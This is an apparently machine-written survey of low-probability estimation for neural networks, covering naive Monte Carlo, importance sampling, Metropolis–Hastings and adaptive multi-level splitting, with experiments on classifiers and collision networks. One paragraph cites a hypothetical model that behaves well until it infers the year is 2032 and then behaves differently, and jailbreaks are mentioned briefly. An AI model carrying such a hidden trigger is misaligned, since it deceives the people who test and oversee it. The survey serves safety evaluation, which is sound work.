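# Low-probability estimation: measuring how often a neural network fails when failures are too rare to sample

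## The problem and why counting failures does not solve it

Low-probability estimation is the task of working out how often a machine-learning model does something so rare that it will probably never happen in a test of reasonable size. The rare behaviour is usually a failure, such as a collision-avoidance network steering towards the other aircraft or a chatbot giving out dangerous instructions. Most of the methods grew out of older work on rare events in physics, finance and manufacturing, and researchers have applied them to neural networks since the late 2010s.

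Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, stated the problem in a general form. It has three ingredients. There is a model M, which turns an input x into an output M(x). There is an input distribution D, a stated probability law from which the inputs come. And there is a yes-or-no property C of the output, with C = 1 when the output has the property and C = 0 when it does not. The quantity to estimate is

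p = Pr over x ∼ D of [ C(M(x)) = 1 ],

the probability that an input from D makes the model produce an output with the property. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, had already posed much the same problem for image classifiers and collision detectors. They used a property function in place of C: a score that is zero or more exactly when the network violates the property. A score is more useful than a bare yes or no, because it also shows how close a harmless input came to failing.

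All three ingredients have to be formal, so that a computer can evaluate them. They can still capture loosely defined properties such as "the model writes buggy code". Wu and Hilton suggest formalising this one by passing the code to GPT-4, asking whether it contains bugs, and letting C = 1 when the reply ends in YES. But p then includes the judge's mistakes. If GPT-4 wrongly reports bugs in one sound program out of ten thousand, an accurate estimator will not return a number near 10⁻⁹, however good the model's code is.

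### What counting costs

The obvious method is naive Monte Carlo, which means drawing n inputs from D, running the model on each, and reporting the fraction that fail, p̂ = k/n, where k is the number of failures. This estimate is unbiased, and it is good enough when failures are common.

For rare failures the trouble is the size of the error. Each run is a coin toss with probability p of a failure, so p̂ has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n). That is a tiny number when p is tiny, which is misleading. If the truth is 10⁻⁹ and the estimate is 0, the estimate is off by only a billionth and is still useless. The sensible yardstick is the error relative to p:

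relative error = √((1−p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np).

The product np is the expected number of failures, so the precision depends only on how many failures turn up, and a 10% error takes about 100 of them whatever p is. Solving the formula for n, as *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) does, shows that a relative error of δ requires 1/(pδ²) runs. For a 10% error, that is 100,000 runs when p = 10⁻³ and 10¹¹ runs when p = 10⁻⁹. At a thousand runs a second, 10¹¹ runs take about three years. The 10% here is one standard deviation, and getting within 10% of the true value 95% of the time requires almost four times as many runs.

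A cleverer analysis of the same data would not do much better. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020), a paper on testing safety-critical systems, proves that when n is far below 1/p, the naive estimate almost certainly misses any fixed relative accuracy. This is because the failure count k is a whole number. If p = 10⁻⁹ and each test consists of a million runs, then in about 999 tests out of 1,000 the count is zero and the estimate is 0. In the remaining test the count is 1 and the estimate is 10⁻⁶, which is a thousand times too high. The average over all these tests is correct, but no single estimate is close to it. Wu and Hilton similarly point out that a sample mean that is almost always 0 cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

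In practice, counting can miss possible failures even with large samples. Webb and colleagues tested a small network that classifies pairs of car trajectories as colliding or not. The network is small enough for formal proof, so they knew in advance that 172 of its properties could be violated. Naive Monte Carlo with 10¹⁰ samples found no violation for 8 of the 172, so a tester who relied on counting would have concluded that violating those 8 was impossible.

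Observing zero failures still puts an upper bound on the failure probability. If the true probability is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1−p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. So after n independent runs without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that p is below 3/n. A million clean runs give a bound of 3 × 10⁻⁶, which still allows for 3,000 failures in a billion uses. Lowering the bound to 10⁻⁹ takes three billion clean runs.

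### Why anyone wants numbers this small

Rare failures matter partly because models are deployed at large scale. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a behaviour with probability 10⁻⁶ per message would occur about 2,500 times a day, and one with probability 10⁻⁹ two or three times. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, are more worried about agents, which run code, manage files and call other services with little supervision. A single bad run can delete a production database. Wu and Hilton note that if a failure would be unacceptable even once, training cannot be trusted to make its probability low enough, since the model may process many more inputs in deployment than in training.

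The other reason is distribution shift, which means that the inputs a model receives in use may not come from D. People may choose them deliberately, as with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safety training, or the world may change so that it no longer matches the training data. Inputs that cause failure and were one in a billion can then become routine. How far p can rise depends on how much more common the shift makes those inputs. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk to other safety researchers, Hilton (2025) called distribution shift the main reason for his interest in tiny probabilities, because it makes the question one about worst-case behaviour.

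These two reasons require different distributions, which are easy to confuse. For the argument from scale, D should resemble real traffic, so that p times the number of uses is a forecast of how many failures will occur. For the argument from shift, D should be wide. Wu and Hilton suggest a distribution that gives some probability to every input the model could meet in deployment, so that a failure on any of them makes p greater than zero. Real traffic doesn't follow such a distribution, so this p can't be used to forecast the number of failures.

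Hilton gives an example of why a wide distribution is useful. Suppose a model behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032, then behaves very differently. A tester could write fake newspaper articles from 2032, but the model might detect a wrong detail, such as an implausible president. So the tester randomises the president's name and the other doubtful details, hoping that some combination leads the model to infer that the year is 2032. That combination may be far too rare to come up in sampling, but a good enough estimator would still account for it.

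An audience member asked why the failure probability on an ordinary distribution should be representative of an adversarial one, if the worry is distribution shift. Hilton replied that adversarial training, which searches for inputs on which a model fails and trains the model on them, has the same difficulty, because somebody has to imagine plausible situations first. He was not sure that this was a good answer. It seems right but incomplete, since a lot still depends on the choice of D.

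The failure probability p can depend heavily on the input distribution D. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model fails only when three independent details in a document are all convincing. If each detail is convincing in one in a thousand documents drawn from D, p is 10⁻⁹. If each is convincing in one in ten, p is 10⁻³, which is a million times higher for the same network and property. Webb and colleagues point out that failing inputs can exist even when D gives no probability to any of them, in which case p is exactly zero. A failure probability depends on both the model and the distribution, so it is meaningless if quoted without D.

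### Random inputs and random answers

In the definition above, only x is random. Wu and Hilton test language models at temperature zero, which means that the model always outputs the token (a word or piece of a word) with the highest logit, the score it computes for each candidate. The same prompt therefore always gives the same next token.

By contrast, chatbots in ordinary use often turn the model's scores into probabilities and pick each token at random, so a single prompt can lead to many different answers. For this case, Liu and colleagues and Yang and colleagues hold the prompt fixed and ask how likely the model is to produce an answer with the property, which is called the prompt's elicitation probability. The probability of any one answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The elicitation probability is the sum of these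 products over all the answers that have the property. There are too many possible answers to compute this sum directly. Even GPT-2 Small, with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, has about 10⁴⁷ possible sequences of ten tokens, according to Yang and colleagues.

The two cases are mathematically equivalent. When someone asked about this at Hilton's talk, he answered that the random bits can be included in D. They are then part of the input, and the model is deterministic again.

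This difference matters in practice. Suppose a model's overall failure rate, averaged over prompts from D and over its own random choices, is one in a million. Every prompt might fail one time in a million, or one prompt in a million might fail every time. Naive Monte Carlo with a fresh prompt on each run cannot tell these cases apart. If one prompt in a million always fails, anyone who finds such a prompt can trigger the failure at will, while people using other prompts never see it. If every prompt fails equally rarely, no prompt is worse than another, and anyone who submits any prompt a million times has about a 63% chance of seeing the failure. So an elicitation probability for one harmless prompt is no evidence about jailbreaks, and an estimate over random prompts at temperature zero misses failures that occur only when the model samples its output randomly.

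### Importance sampling

If failures are too rare under D, one can draw from some other distribution Q in which they are common, and correct for having done so. Write D(x) and Q(x) for the probabilities that the two distributions give to an input x, and let 1[x fails] be 1 when x fails and 0 when it does not. Then

p = average over D of 1[x fails] = average over Q of (D(x)/Q(x)) · 1[x fails].

This holds because averaging over Q multiplies each term by Q(x), which cancels the Q(x) underneath. The ratio D(x)/Q(x) is the weight of the draw. Suppose that a single input fails, that D gives it probability 10⁻⁶, and that Q gives it one half:

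- Drawing from D: the failure comes up once in a million draws and counts as 1, so the average is 10⁻⁶ × 1 = 10⁻⁶.
- Drawing from Q: the failure comes up every other draw and counts as 10⁻⁶/0.5 = 2 × 10⁻⁶, so the average is 0.5 × 2 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁶.

A thousand draws from Q give the same answer with an error of about 3%, while naive Monte Carlo would need a billion draws to be as accurate.

The best possible Q contains only failing inputs and keeps them in the same proportions as D. Every weight then equals p exactly, so a single draw gives p. But you can't write down that Q without already knowing p. The Qs used in practice are guesses at the ideal one, and they go wrong mostly by covering some failures far better than others.

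Now suppose there are two failing inputs, A with probability 10⁻⁷ under D and B with probability 9 × 10⁻⁷, so that p is again 10⁻⁶. Suppose also that Q draws A half the time and B once in a million draws. A test of a thousand draws will include A about 500 times, and 999 tests out of 1,000 will not include B at all. The estimate is then about 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the true value, yet it looks reliable because the test has found hundreds of failures, all with equal weights, and the calculated error is only 3%. In the remaining test, B appears with a weight of 0.9, and the estimate is about 900 times the true value. The method is still unbiased, meaning that its estimates average to p over many tests, as long as Q gives some probability to every failing input that D can produce. But that condition is much too weak to make the estimate from a single test reliable.

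Yang and colleagues call this under-coverage, and warn that a tester cannot use well-behaved weights on the failures they have seen to certify anything about the failures they have not. Hilton describes the same trade-off. Q has to concentrate on the failures, but if it concentrates on a small part of them, the rest get huge weights, which bring back the variance that importance sampling was supposed to remove.

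Importance sampling works less well on long inputs and outputs, because the weight of a sequence is the product of one ratio per token. If each ratio is 10% too high, the weight of a 100-token sequence is too high by a factor of nearly 14,000. Webb and colleagues avoided importance sampling because it tends to do badly when inputs have many dimensions.

If Q misses every failure, the estimate is zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes this as a common result for the rarest targets, when a sampler that searches through possible prompts finds none that triggers the output. Such a zero is less informative than a zero from naive Monte Carlo. After n draws from D without a failure, the tester knows that p is probably below 3/n, but if the draws come from Q, the same reasoning only bounds the failure probability under Q. It gives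 no useful bound on p unless the tester can also show that the weights are small on the inputs that were not drawn.

### Metropolis–Hastings

Importance sampling requires samples from Q, and the attractive choices of Q are hard to sample from. One example is D restricted to inputs that fail. For any given x, we can easily compute D(x) and check whether x fails, but we don't know the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one.

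Metropolis–Hastings gets around this with a random walk. It starts at some input and repeats the following steps:

1. Propose a small random change to the current input, such as a nudge to some pixels or a different word in one position.
2. Compare the target probability of the new input with that of the current one.
3. If the new input is at least as probable, move there. If it is less probable, move there with a chance equal to the ratio of the two, so that an input a quarter as probable gets accepted one time in four.
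4. After a rejection, stay put and count the current input again.

The rule above uses only the ratio of two probabilities, so the unknown constant cancels. It assumes that a step and its reverse are equally likely to be proposed. If they are not, the ratio is multiplied by the chance of proposing the step back divided by the chance of proposing the step forward.

Suppose one input is four times as probable as another. The walk always accepts a proposed move to the more probable input, and accepts the reverse move a quarter of the time. Moves in the two directions are equally frequent only when the walk spends four times as long at the more probable input, which matches the target distribution. The same balance holds for every pair of inputs at once, so the walk ends up with the right distribution.

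This guarantee holds only in the long run. Early positions depend on where the walk started, so users discard an initial stretch, known as the burn-in. Neighbouring positions also resemble each other, so a thousand steps give less information than a thousand independent draws. And a walk that takes small steps can stay in one cluster of failing inputs for a very long time without reaching another, which is another cause of under-coverage.

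A walk over the failing inputs produces examples of failures in the right proportions, but it does not give their total probability under D. That total is p, the constant that cancelled, so any estimator built on Metropolis–Hastings needs an additional method to recover it. For this, Webb and colleagues brought adaptive multi-level splitting to neural networks. The method writes p as a product of larger probabilities and estimates them one after another.

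## 2019: a probability in place of a yes-or-no verification

Before Webb and colleagues presented their method at a machine-learning conference in 2019, researchers had two main ways to check how a network behaves on a given set of inputs. One was formal verification, in which a program called a solver either finds an input in the set that violates a stated property or proves that none exists. Researchers call the property satisfiable if some input in the set violates it, and unsatisfiable if none does, because the condition the solver tries to satisfy is the violation. The other way was to estimate the smallest change to an input that alters the network's answer.

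Formal verification gives only a yes or a no. If a solver finds an input that violates the property, the user still does not know whether one input in ten violates it or one in a trillion. If no such input exists, proving so can take impossibly long. The problem is NP-hard, so probably no exact method runs in time polynomial in the network's size, and the solvers of 2018 could not verify ordinary image classifiers. Solvers have improved since. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe test problems on networks with about a hundred to 138 million parameters. But the two image classifiers in the competition's vision-transformer benchmark have fewer than 80,000 parameters each and only two or three layers, because the team that proposed them shrank them to account for how hard such networks are to verify.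 Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

In 2018, Weng and colleagues published a method for estimating the size of the smallest harmful change, and it scaled to large networks. Webb and colleagues object that the estimate is supposed to be a lower bound, yet it is often larger than a harmful change that has already been found. Even a correct estimate gives only the distance to the nearest bad input, which is little guide to how common bad inputs are.

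### The framework

Webb and colleagues start from the view that most users need neither a proof nor a perfect network. Their example is a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. Such a network will probably make some mistakes and be too large to verify, but the manufacturer still has to decide whether to put it on the road. It helps to know how often the network fails and whether that rate is below the risk the manufacturer will accept.

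The framework uses the trained network, input distribution D (which Webb and colleagues call the input model) and property function s(x) introduced in the previous section. One of their examples is a network that steers an unmanned aircraft away from a second aircraft by choosing among five commands, such as "hard left". Its inputs are the positions, headings and speeds of the two aircraft, and s is zero or more when the network picks a command that would lead to a collision.

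Most of the experiments use images. Take one picture x′ and add noise to every pixel, drawn uniformly between −ε and +ε for some small number ε. The possible noisy pictures fill a box around x′, and D is the uniform distribution on that box. Let c be the class that the network assigns to the clean picture, and let z_i(x) be its logit for class i on the picture x. The score is

s(x) = max over i ≠ c of [ z_i(x) − z_c(x) ],

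the best wrong logit minus the right one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clean picture of a 3 gets a logit of 7 for "3" and its next highest, 4, for "8". Its score is −3. If some noise moves the two logits to 5.0 and 5.2, the score is 0.2, and the noisy picture is an adversarial example, a slightly altered input that changes the network's answer. "Right" here means the network's own answer on the clean picture. If the network misreads the clean picture, the score shows how easily noise moves it away from a wrong answer.

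The failure probability is then an integral over the box:

p = ∫ 1[s(x) ≥ 0] D(x) dx.

With uniform noise, p is the fraction of the box's volume that adversarial examples occupy. Verifying the network amounts to showing that p is zero, except that p can also be zero when violations exist but occupy no volume. Computing s only requires running the network forwards, so the framework places no conditions on the architecture, whereas the solvers of the time mostly needed piecewise-linear networks and Weng's estimate needed gradients.

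### Adaptive multi-level splitting

Webb and colleagues estimated the integral with multi-level splitting, which Sebastian Nowozin, a machine-learning researcher, had suggested. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (Cérou and Guyader, 2014) traces the method to the 1950s, when physicists used it to study particle transmission and the shapes of polymer molecules.

The idea is to approach the rare event in stages. Choose a rising sequence of levels for the score, L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K, with the last one equal to zero. An input whose score reaches zero has also reached every lower level, so

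p = Pr[s ≥ L₁] × Pr[s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁] × … × Pr[s ≥ 0 given s ≥ L_{K−1}].

If each factor is about a tenth, a few thousand samples are enough to estimate it, and nine such factors multiply to 10⁻⁹. The right levels aren't known in advance, so the adaptive version (AMLS) sets them from the samples as it runs. Estimating the later factors also requires samples from D restricted to inputs that have already reached some level, and Metropolis–Hastings generates these.

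The algorithm has three settings: the number of inputs N, the surviving fraction ρ, and the number of Metropolis–Hastings steps M. It runs as follows:

1. Draw N inputs from D and compute their scores.
2. Set the next level at the score that a fraction ρ of the inputs reach. If that score is above zero, use zero instead.
3. Record the share of inputs at or above the level. Until the last round this share is simply ρ, unless some scores are tied.
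4. Discard the inputs below the level, and fill the set up to N again by drawing copies of the survivors at random.
5. Move each copy by M Metropolis–Hastings steps, rejecting any move that would take its score below the level.
6. If the level is still below zero, compute the new scores and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop, and multiply all the recorded shares to get p̂.

With ρ = 0.1 and N = 10,000, the first round keeps the 1,000 highest-scoring inputs and ends with about ten copies of each. These inputs follow the right distribution for the next round, because discarding the low scorers does not change the proportions among the rest. But identical copies add no information, so the moves in step 5 spread them out, and the next round starts with closer to 10,000 separate inputs.

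For uniform noise, the Metropolis–Hastings rule is simple. All pictures in the box are equally probable, so the walk accepts a proposed picture if it is in the box and its score is at or above the level, and otherwise stays put. Each proposal takes one forward pass of the network. Webb and colleagues adjust each copy's step length separately. If a copy accepts fewer than 23.4% of its proposals, they halve its step length, and if it accepts more, they multiply the length by 1.02. They also move all N inputs in every round, while an earlier version of the algorithm moved only the copies that had replaced discarded inputs. Moving all of them takes more computation but keeps the samples from growing too alike over many levels.

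AMLS would not work if the score s were only yes-or-no, with −1 for every harmless input and +1 for every violation. If violations are rare, nearly all N inputs score −1, so step 2 sets the level at −1 and every input survives. The recorded share is 1, and the next round starts where the last one did. The algorithm needs a score that rises as inputs get closer to a violation, so that it can select the closer ones before it has found any violations.

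### The stopping threshold

If no allowed input violates the property, the levels keep rising towards the highest score any input can achieve but never reach zero, so the basic algorithm would run forever. Earlier users of splitting mostly knew that their rare event was possible, but someone testing a neural network usually doesn't know whether a violation exists.

Webb and colleagues therefore choose a threshold P_min in advance. Each recorded share is at most 1, so the running product can never increase. Once it drops below P_min, the final estimate must be below P_min too, so the algorithm stops and returns zero. In one experiment they set P_min to e^(−250), or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. Reaching that threshold with ρ = 0.1 takes 109 rounds, or roughly a billion forward passes at N = 10⁴ and M = 1000.

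### What splitting costs and saves

With the settings that Webb and colleagues used most (ρ = 0.1, N = 10⁴ and M = 1000), estimating a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ takes nine levels, since 0.1⁹ = 10⁻⁹. Each level moves 10⁴ inputs by 1000 steps, which takes 10⁷ forward passes, so the whole run takes about 9 × 10⁷.

To work out the error, assume for now that every round starts with N independent inputs from exactly the right distribution. Each share is then an ordinary Monte Carlo estimate of a probability of 0.1, with a relative error of √((1−ρ)/(ρN)) = √(0.9/1000), or 3%. When independent estimates are multiplied, the squares of their relative errors add up, at least while the errors are small, so

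relative error of p̂ ≈ √(K(1−ρ)/(ρN)) = √(9 × 0.0009) = 0.09.

To get the same error, naive Monte Carlo would need about 1.2 × 10¹¹ samples, nearly 1,400 times as many forward passes.

The algorithm sets almost all of the shares to exactly 0.1, but the levels contain some error. A level that comes from 10,000 random scores will be slightly too high or too low, so the true chance of passing it is slightly less or more than a tenth. Cérou and Guyader proved that, for large N, the error is the same as if the best levels had been known and fixed beforehand.

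The advantage of AMLS over naive Monte Carlo grows quickly as p shrinks, because each tenfold drop in p adds only one level. At p = 10⁻¹⁸, the same settings take 18 rounds and 1.8 × 10⁸ forward passes, for an idealised error of about 13%, while naive Monte Carlo would need about 6 × 10¹⁹ samples for the same error. Naive Monte Carlo is more efficient when failures are more common. At p = 10⁻³, it reaches an error of 5% with fewer than 400,000 forward passes, while AMLS with these settings uses 3 × 10⁷. The two methods need the same number of forward passes for the same error at some p between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶.

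Most of the computation goes into Metropolis–Hastings. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithms in an Idealized Case*, studied a version of splitting that discards only a few inputs per round and can draw each replacement directly from the right distribution. For a given accuracy, and ignoring the time spent sorting scores, the computation it needs is proportional to (log p)² − log p, compared with (1−p)/p for naive Monte Carlo. At p = 10⁻⁹ those numbers are about 450 and a billion, so splitting with direct draws would need about two million times less computation. In practice each replacement takes a random walk of M forward passes instead of one, which uses up most of that advantage.

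### Tests on a network with known answers

Webb and colleagues first tried AMLS on the small, six-input collision-detection network from the previous section. Of its 500 properties, 172 are satisfiable and 328 are not. For each property, D was uniform over the inputs that the property covers.

AMLS returned zero for all 328 unsatisfiable properties and a positive estimate for all 172 satisfiable ones, including the 8 that naive Monte Carlo had missed. The satisfiable properties are the meaningful test, because AMLS can return a positive estimate only if it reaches inputs that violate the property, and the unsatisfiable properties have no such inputs. Naive Monte Carlo also returned zero for all 328.

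A typical AMLS run took about 3 seconds, and a naive one about 3 minutes. This gap overstates AMLS's advantage a little, because the naive runs used 10¹⁰ samples for every property, even common violations that needed only a few thousand. For the rarest properties, it understates the advantage, because even 3 minutes of naive sampling gave no usable estimate.

To check the accuracy of the positive AMLS estimates, Webb and colleagues compared them with naive Monte Carlo estimates on the properties with p above 10^(−6.5), or about one in three million. For these properties, 10¹⁰ naive samples contain at least 3,000 violations, so the naive estimate is accurate to about 2%. The AMLS estimates at ρ = 0.1 were close to it. For properties with smaller p, they had no precise estimate to compare against. They ran AMLS 30 times on each property and got nearly the same answer every time, but this doesn't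 rule out a bias shared by all the runs. For the 8 properties whose violations naive Monte Carlo missed, finding none in 10¹⁰ samples shows, with 95% confidence in each case, that p is below 3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

They also varied the settings, trying ρ at 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5, N from 10³ to 10⁵ and M from 100 to 1000. Changing N made no visible difference. Raising ρ introduced a bias, which was worse for rarer violations. M hardly mattered at ρ = 0.1, but at 0.25 and 0.5 the estimates depended heavily on it and improved with longer walks.

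The result for ρ goes against the idealised theory. Bréhier and colleagues proved that with perfect sampling it is best to discard a single input per round, which means a ρ close to 1. The difference is probably due to the number of rounds. Reaching 10⁻⁹ takes 9 rounds at ρ = 0.1 and 30 at ρ = 0.5, and every round is another chance for imperfect moves to distort the sample. A high ρ also helps less when the algorithm moves every input in every round. In the example above, going from 0.1 to 0.5 would cut the idealised error from 9% to 5.5% but more than triple the computation. Spending the same extra computation on a larger N, with ρ still at 0.1, would cut the error to about 5%.

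### Larger inputs and a larger network

The next experiments used pictures from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs described by 3,072 numbers each. Webb and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 256 units on each dataset. They then took ten test pictures and estimated the share of adversarial examples in boxes of various sizes around each one. The largest box, with ε = 1, covers every possible picture.

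As the box shrank, the estimates fell smoothly, and they agreed with naive Monte Carlo wherever failures were common enough for it to work. Naive Monte Carlo used 5 × 10⁹ samples and took about twenty minutes per estimate, while AMLS took a few minutes. On MNIST, random walks of M = 250 steps gave acceptable accuracy and M = 1000 gave high accuracy. CIFAR-10 needed up to 2,000 steps for comparable results, as one would expect, since a random walk takes longer to explore a space with more dimensions. On both datasets, estimates for the rarest failures were the most sensitive to M.

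For the smaller boxes, where naive Monte Carlo found no failures, Webb and colleagues used the estimates from the longest walks as the reference. The estimates from shorter walks approached it as M increased. This is a sensible check, but it only catches errors that the longest walks can correct. If even 2,000 steps can't reach part of the failing region, the estimates will still converge, but to a wrong value.

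The largest network they tested was a DenseNet image classifier with about two million parameters, on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with a hundred classes. Memory limits forced them to reduce N to 300 pictures. Only 30 inputs then survive each round, so even the idealised error is 17% per level and more than 50% over nine levels. That may be good enough for a probability of 10⁻⁹, since often only the order of magnitude matters. AMLS took between five and fifteen minutes per estimate and agreed with naive Monte Carlo, which took about an hour. But the naive runs used only five million samples, which contain about five failures when p = 10⁻⁶, so they could not confirm estimates of much smaller probabilities.

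### Comparison with certificates

In the last experiment Webb and colleagues used networks that come with partial proofs of robustness. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, had developed a way to train them. Their networks are made of ReLUs, units that leave a positive input as it is and turn a negative one into zero. As a picture moves around in its box, the network's outputs trace out a set with a complicated shape. Wong and Kolter enclose that set in a larger one that is easier to search, and they do so in three steps:

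1. Compute a lower bound ℓ and an upper bound u on the input to each ReLU, over all pictures in the box.
2. If ℓ is negative and u is positive, replace the unit's bent line with the triangle between the bend and a straight line joining its two ends. If ℓ = −1 and u = 1, for example, a real ReLU turns an input of 0 into 0, while the triangle allows any output from 0 to 0.5.
3. Within these looser rules, find the smallest possible margin between the right logit and each wrong one.

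If the smallest margin is positive for every wrong class, no point in the larger set changes the network's answer, so no picture in the box can change it, and the original picture has a certificate. All the constraints are linear, so step 3 is a standard optimisation problem, but solving it for every picture and every class would be too slow. Wong and Kolter instead compute a guaranteed lower bound on the margin with a single backward pass through a modified copy of the network. This is fast enough to do during training, so they can train the network to improve its worst case within the larger set. On MNIST they obtained a classifier whose test error provably stays below 5.8% when an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.1.

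A certificate is a proof, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the network can fail. The larger set contains outputs that no real picture produces, and one of those may be the reason the margin is too small to certify.

Webb and colleagues trained a network of the same design on MNIST for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) normally, then for another 100 with Wong and Kolter's robust training method, using a target of ε = 0.1. At several points during the robust training, they ran AMLS on 50 test pictures with noise of ε = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. At 0.1, the network was already robust on most of the pictures before robust training. At 0.2, robust training helped. At 0.3, well above the training target, robustness began to decline after about 20 epochs.

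They could not have learned this from the certificates, because the computation ran out of memory for ε = 0.2 and 0.3 at every stage, and for ε = 0.1 before epoch 32. The memory needed to compute a certificate depends on how many ReLUs can switch between zero and non-zero within the box. AMLS did not run out of memory in any of these cases.

Where both methods worked, together they bounded the share of robust pictures. A positive estimate from AMLS means it found adversarial examples, so the picture is certainly not robust. The share of pictures with an estimate of zero is therefore an upper bound, and the share with a certificate is a lower bound. As a hypothetical example, if AMLS returned zero for 45 of the 50 pictures and 40 had certificates, between 80% and 90% of the pictures would be robust. The five pictures with an estimate of zero but no certificate would remain undecided.

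Webb and colleagues add that they can make their upper bound as tight as they like by lowering P_min, while nobody can control how loose the certificates are. This seems too optimistic, because lowering P_min helps only if the random walks can reach the adversarial examples. Their claim that the bound is meaningful even when loose seems better supported, since it gives the share of pictures on which failures are rarer than a chosen threshold, but this also depends on the walks reaching the adversarial examples.

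Because the box has 784 dimensions, adversarial examples could fill a wide region of it even if their share of the volume were close to e^(−250), the threshold at which AMLS reports zero. A smaller box inside it with sides 73% as long takes up about 0.73⁷⁸⁴ of the volume, which is roughly e^(−250). Random noise would almost never land in the smaller box, but somebody looking for an adversarial example there might well find one.

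### How far to trust an estimate

Webb and colleagues concede that their measure may be unsuitable when there is a capable adversary. The distance to the nearest violating input may then matter more than how common such inputs are, and AMLS can miss violations whose total probability is below P_min. They recommend the measure for cases where failures arise by chance, where perfect robustness is unrealistic, or where the network is too large to verify.

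A positive estimate is a kind of proof that violations exist, although its value is still a statistical estimate. With ρ = 0.1, at least a tenth of the inputs in the final round violate the property, and anyone can check them by running the network. Webb and colleagues suggest that one could also train on them. The only doubt is about inputs almost exactly on the boundary, where rounding errors can decide the outcome. For this reason, the organisers of the 2026 verification competition re-run every claimed violation in one fixed software environment, but Ladner and colleagues warn that borderline cases can still change with the details of the computation.

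The accuracy of that estimate depends on the random walks. Bréhier and colleagues proved that AMLS is unbiased if every round draws exact samples from the restricted distribution and the scores vary continuously, so that ties do not occur. Metropolis–Hastings meets the first condition only in the limit of infinitely many steps. With a finite number of steps M, it biases the estimate and leaves the samples correlated.

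Poor mixing, where walks explore too slowly, also adds to the variance. Cérou and Guyader give a formula that splits the squared error into two parts. One is essentially the idealised error from the example above, which better mixing cannot remove. The other depends on how much a sample's chance of eventually reaching the final level varies with its current position. This part is zero if the moves in each round make every sample independent of its starting point, because all samples then have the same chance, but it can be very large if only a few samples are in a position to reach the final level.

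Suppose the inputs fall into two regions that a walk can't cross between. Scores in region A rise quickly at first but stop short of zero. Region B contains all the failures, but its scores rise late. The early rounds select for high scores, so they discard nearly everything in B. Say that at some level only one in 100,000 of the remaining inputs belongs to B. A set of 10,000 samples then contains 0.1 inputs from B on average, so at least nine runs in ten have none left. Those runs continue in A until they hit P_min, and return zero. If the average over all runs is correct, the other runs must return at least ten times the true value on average. AMLS can therefore be unbiased and still be badly wrong in every run.

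This is why a zero from AMLS does not prove that a property is unsatisfiable, and it is also weaker evidence than P_min suggests. If 10¹⁰ naive samples contain no failures, a tester can state an upper bound on p with 95% confidence without assuming anything about the network. An AMLS run that ends at 10⁻¹⁰⁹ has no comparable guarantee, because that figure assumes that the walks did not miss the region containing the failures. More and longer walks reduce this risk, as would better proposals. Webb and colleagues chose a plain random walk because it was simple and already worked well, but they suggested replacing it with moves that use gradients, as some later, faster estimators do.

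## 2019 to 2023: estimators for images, control systems and driving

Webb and colleagues treated the network as a black box that returns scores, so their random walks searched for failures using only those scores. Other researchers in the same period gave their estimators more information, such as the network's weights or the failures of earlier versions of the same system. Most of them used importance sampling, and their methods differ mainly in how they chose Q, the distribution they sampled from.

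### Finding the failures from the weights

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed ruling out most of the input space by proof and sampling only in the remainder. Their property concerns pairs of inputs. If two inputs drawn from D lie within a distance δ of each other, the network's outputs should differ by at most k times as much as the inputs do. They call a network probabilistically robust if this holds with probability at least 1 − ε. The check has four steps:

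1. Place two copies of the network side by side, so that a pair of inputs becomes a single input to a larger network.
2. Start from the outputs that violate the property and work backwards to the inputs by abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis that replaces a complicated set with a simpler one containing it. This gives a collection of polyhedra (regions with flat sides) that contains every violating pair, and usually some harmless pairs too.
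3. Draw pairs inside each polyhedron, discard those further apart than δ, and estimate the probability of a violation from the rest by importance sampling.
4. Add up the estimates and compare the total with ε.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the polyhedra have a total probability of 10⁻⁶ and that violations account for a tenth of it, so p is 10⁻⁷. A thousand draws inside the polyhedra would then estimate p to within about 9%, while naive Monte Carlo would need about a billion draws to do the same. Even if none of the thousand draws were a violation, the tester would still have a proof that p is at most 10⁻⁶, which ordinary importance sampling does not provide.

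The saving depends on how tightly the polyhedra fit. If they cover half of the input space, the method is hardly better than naive Monte Carlo. The definition also works poorly for data such as photographs. Two photographs drawn independently are almost never close to each other, so step 3 would discard nearly everything. Mangal and colleagues were still implementing the algorithm and reported no experiments, so it is unclear how well it would work on a real network. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) later combined proofs with probabilities, using a search method that splits a problem into parts and computes bounds for each.

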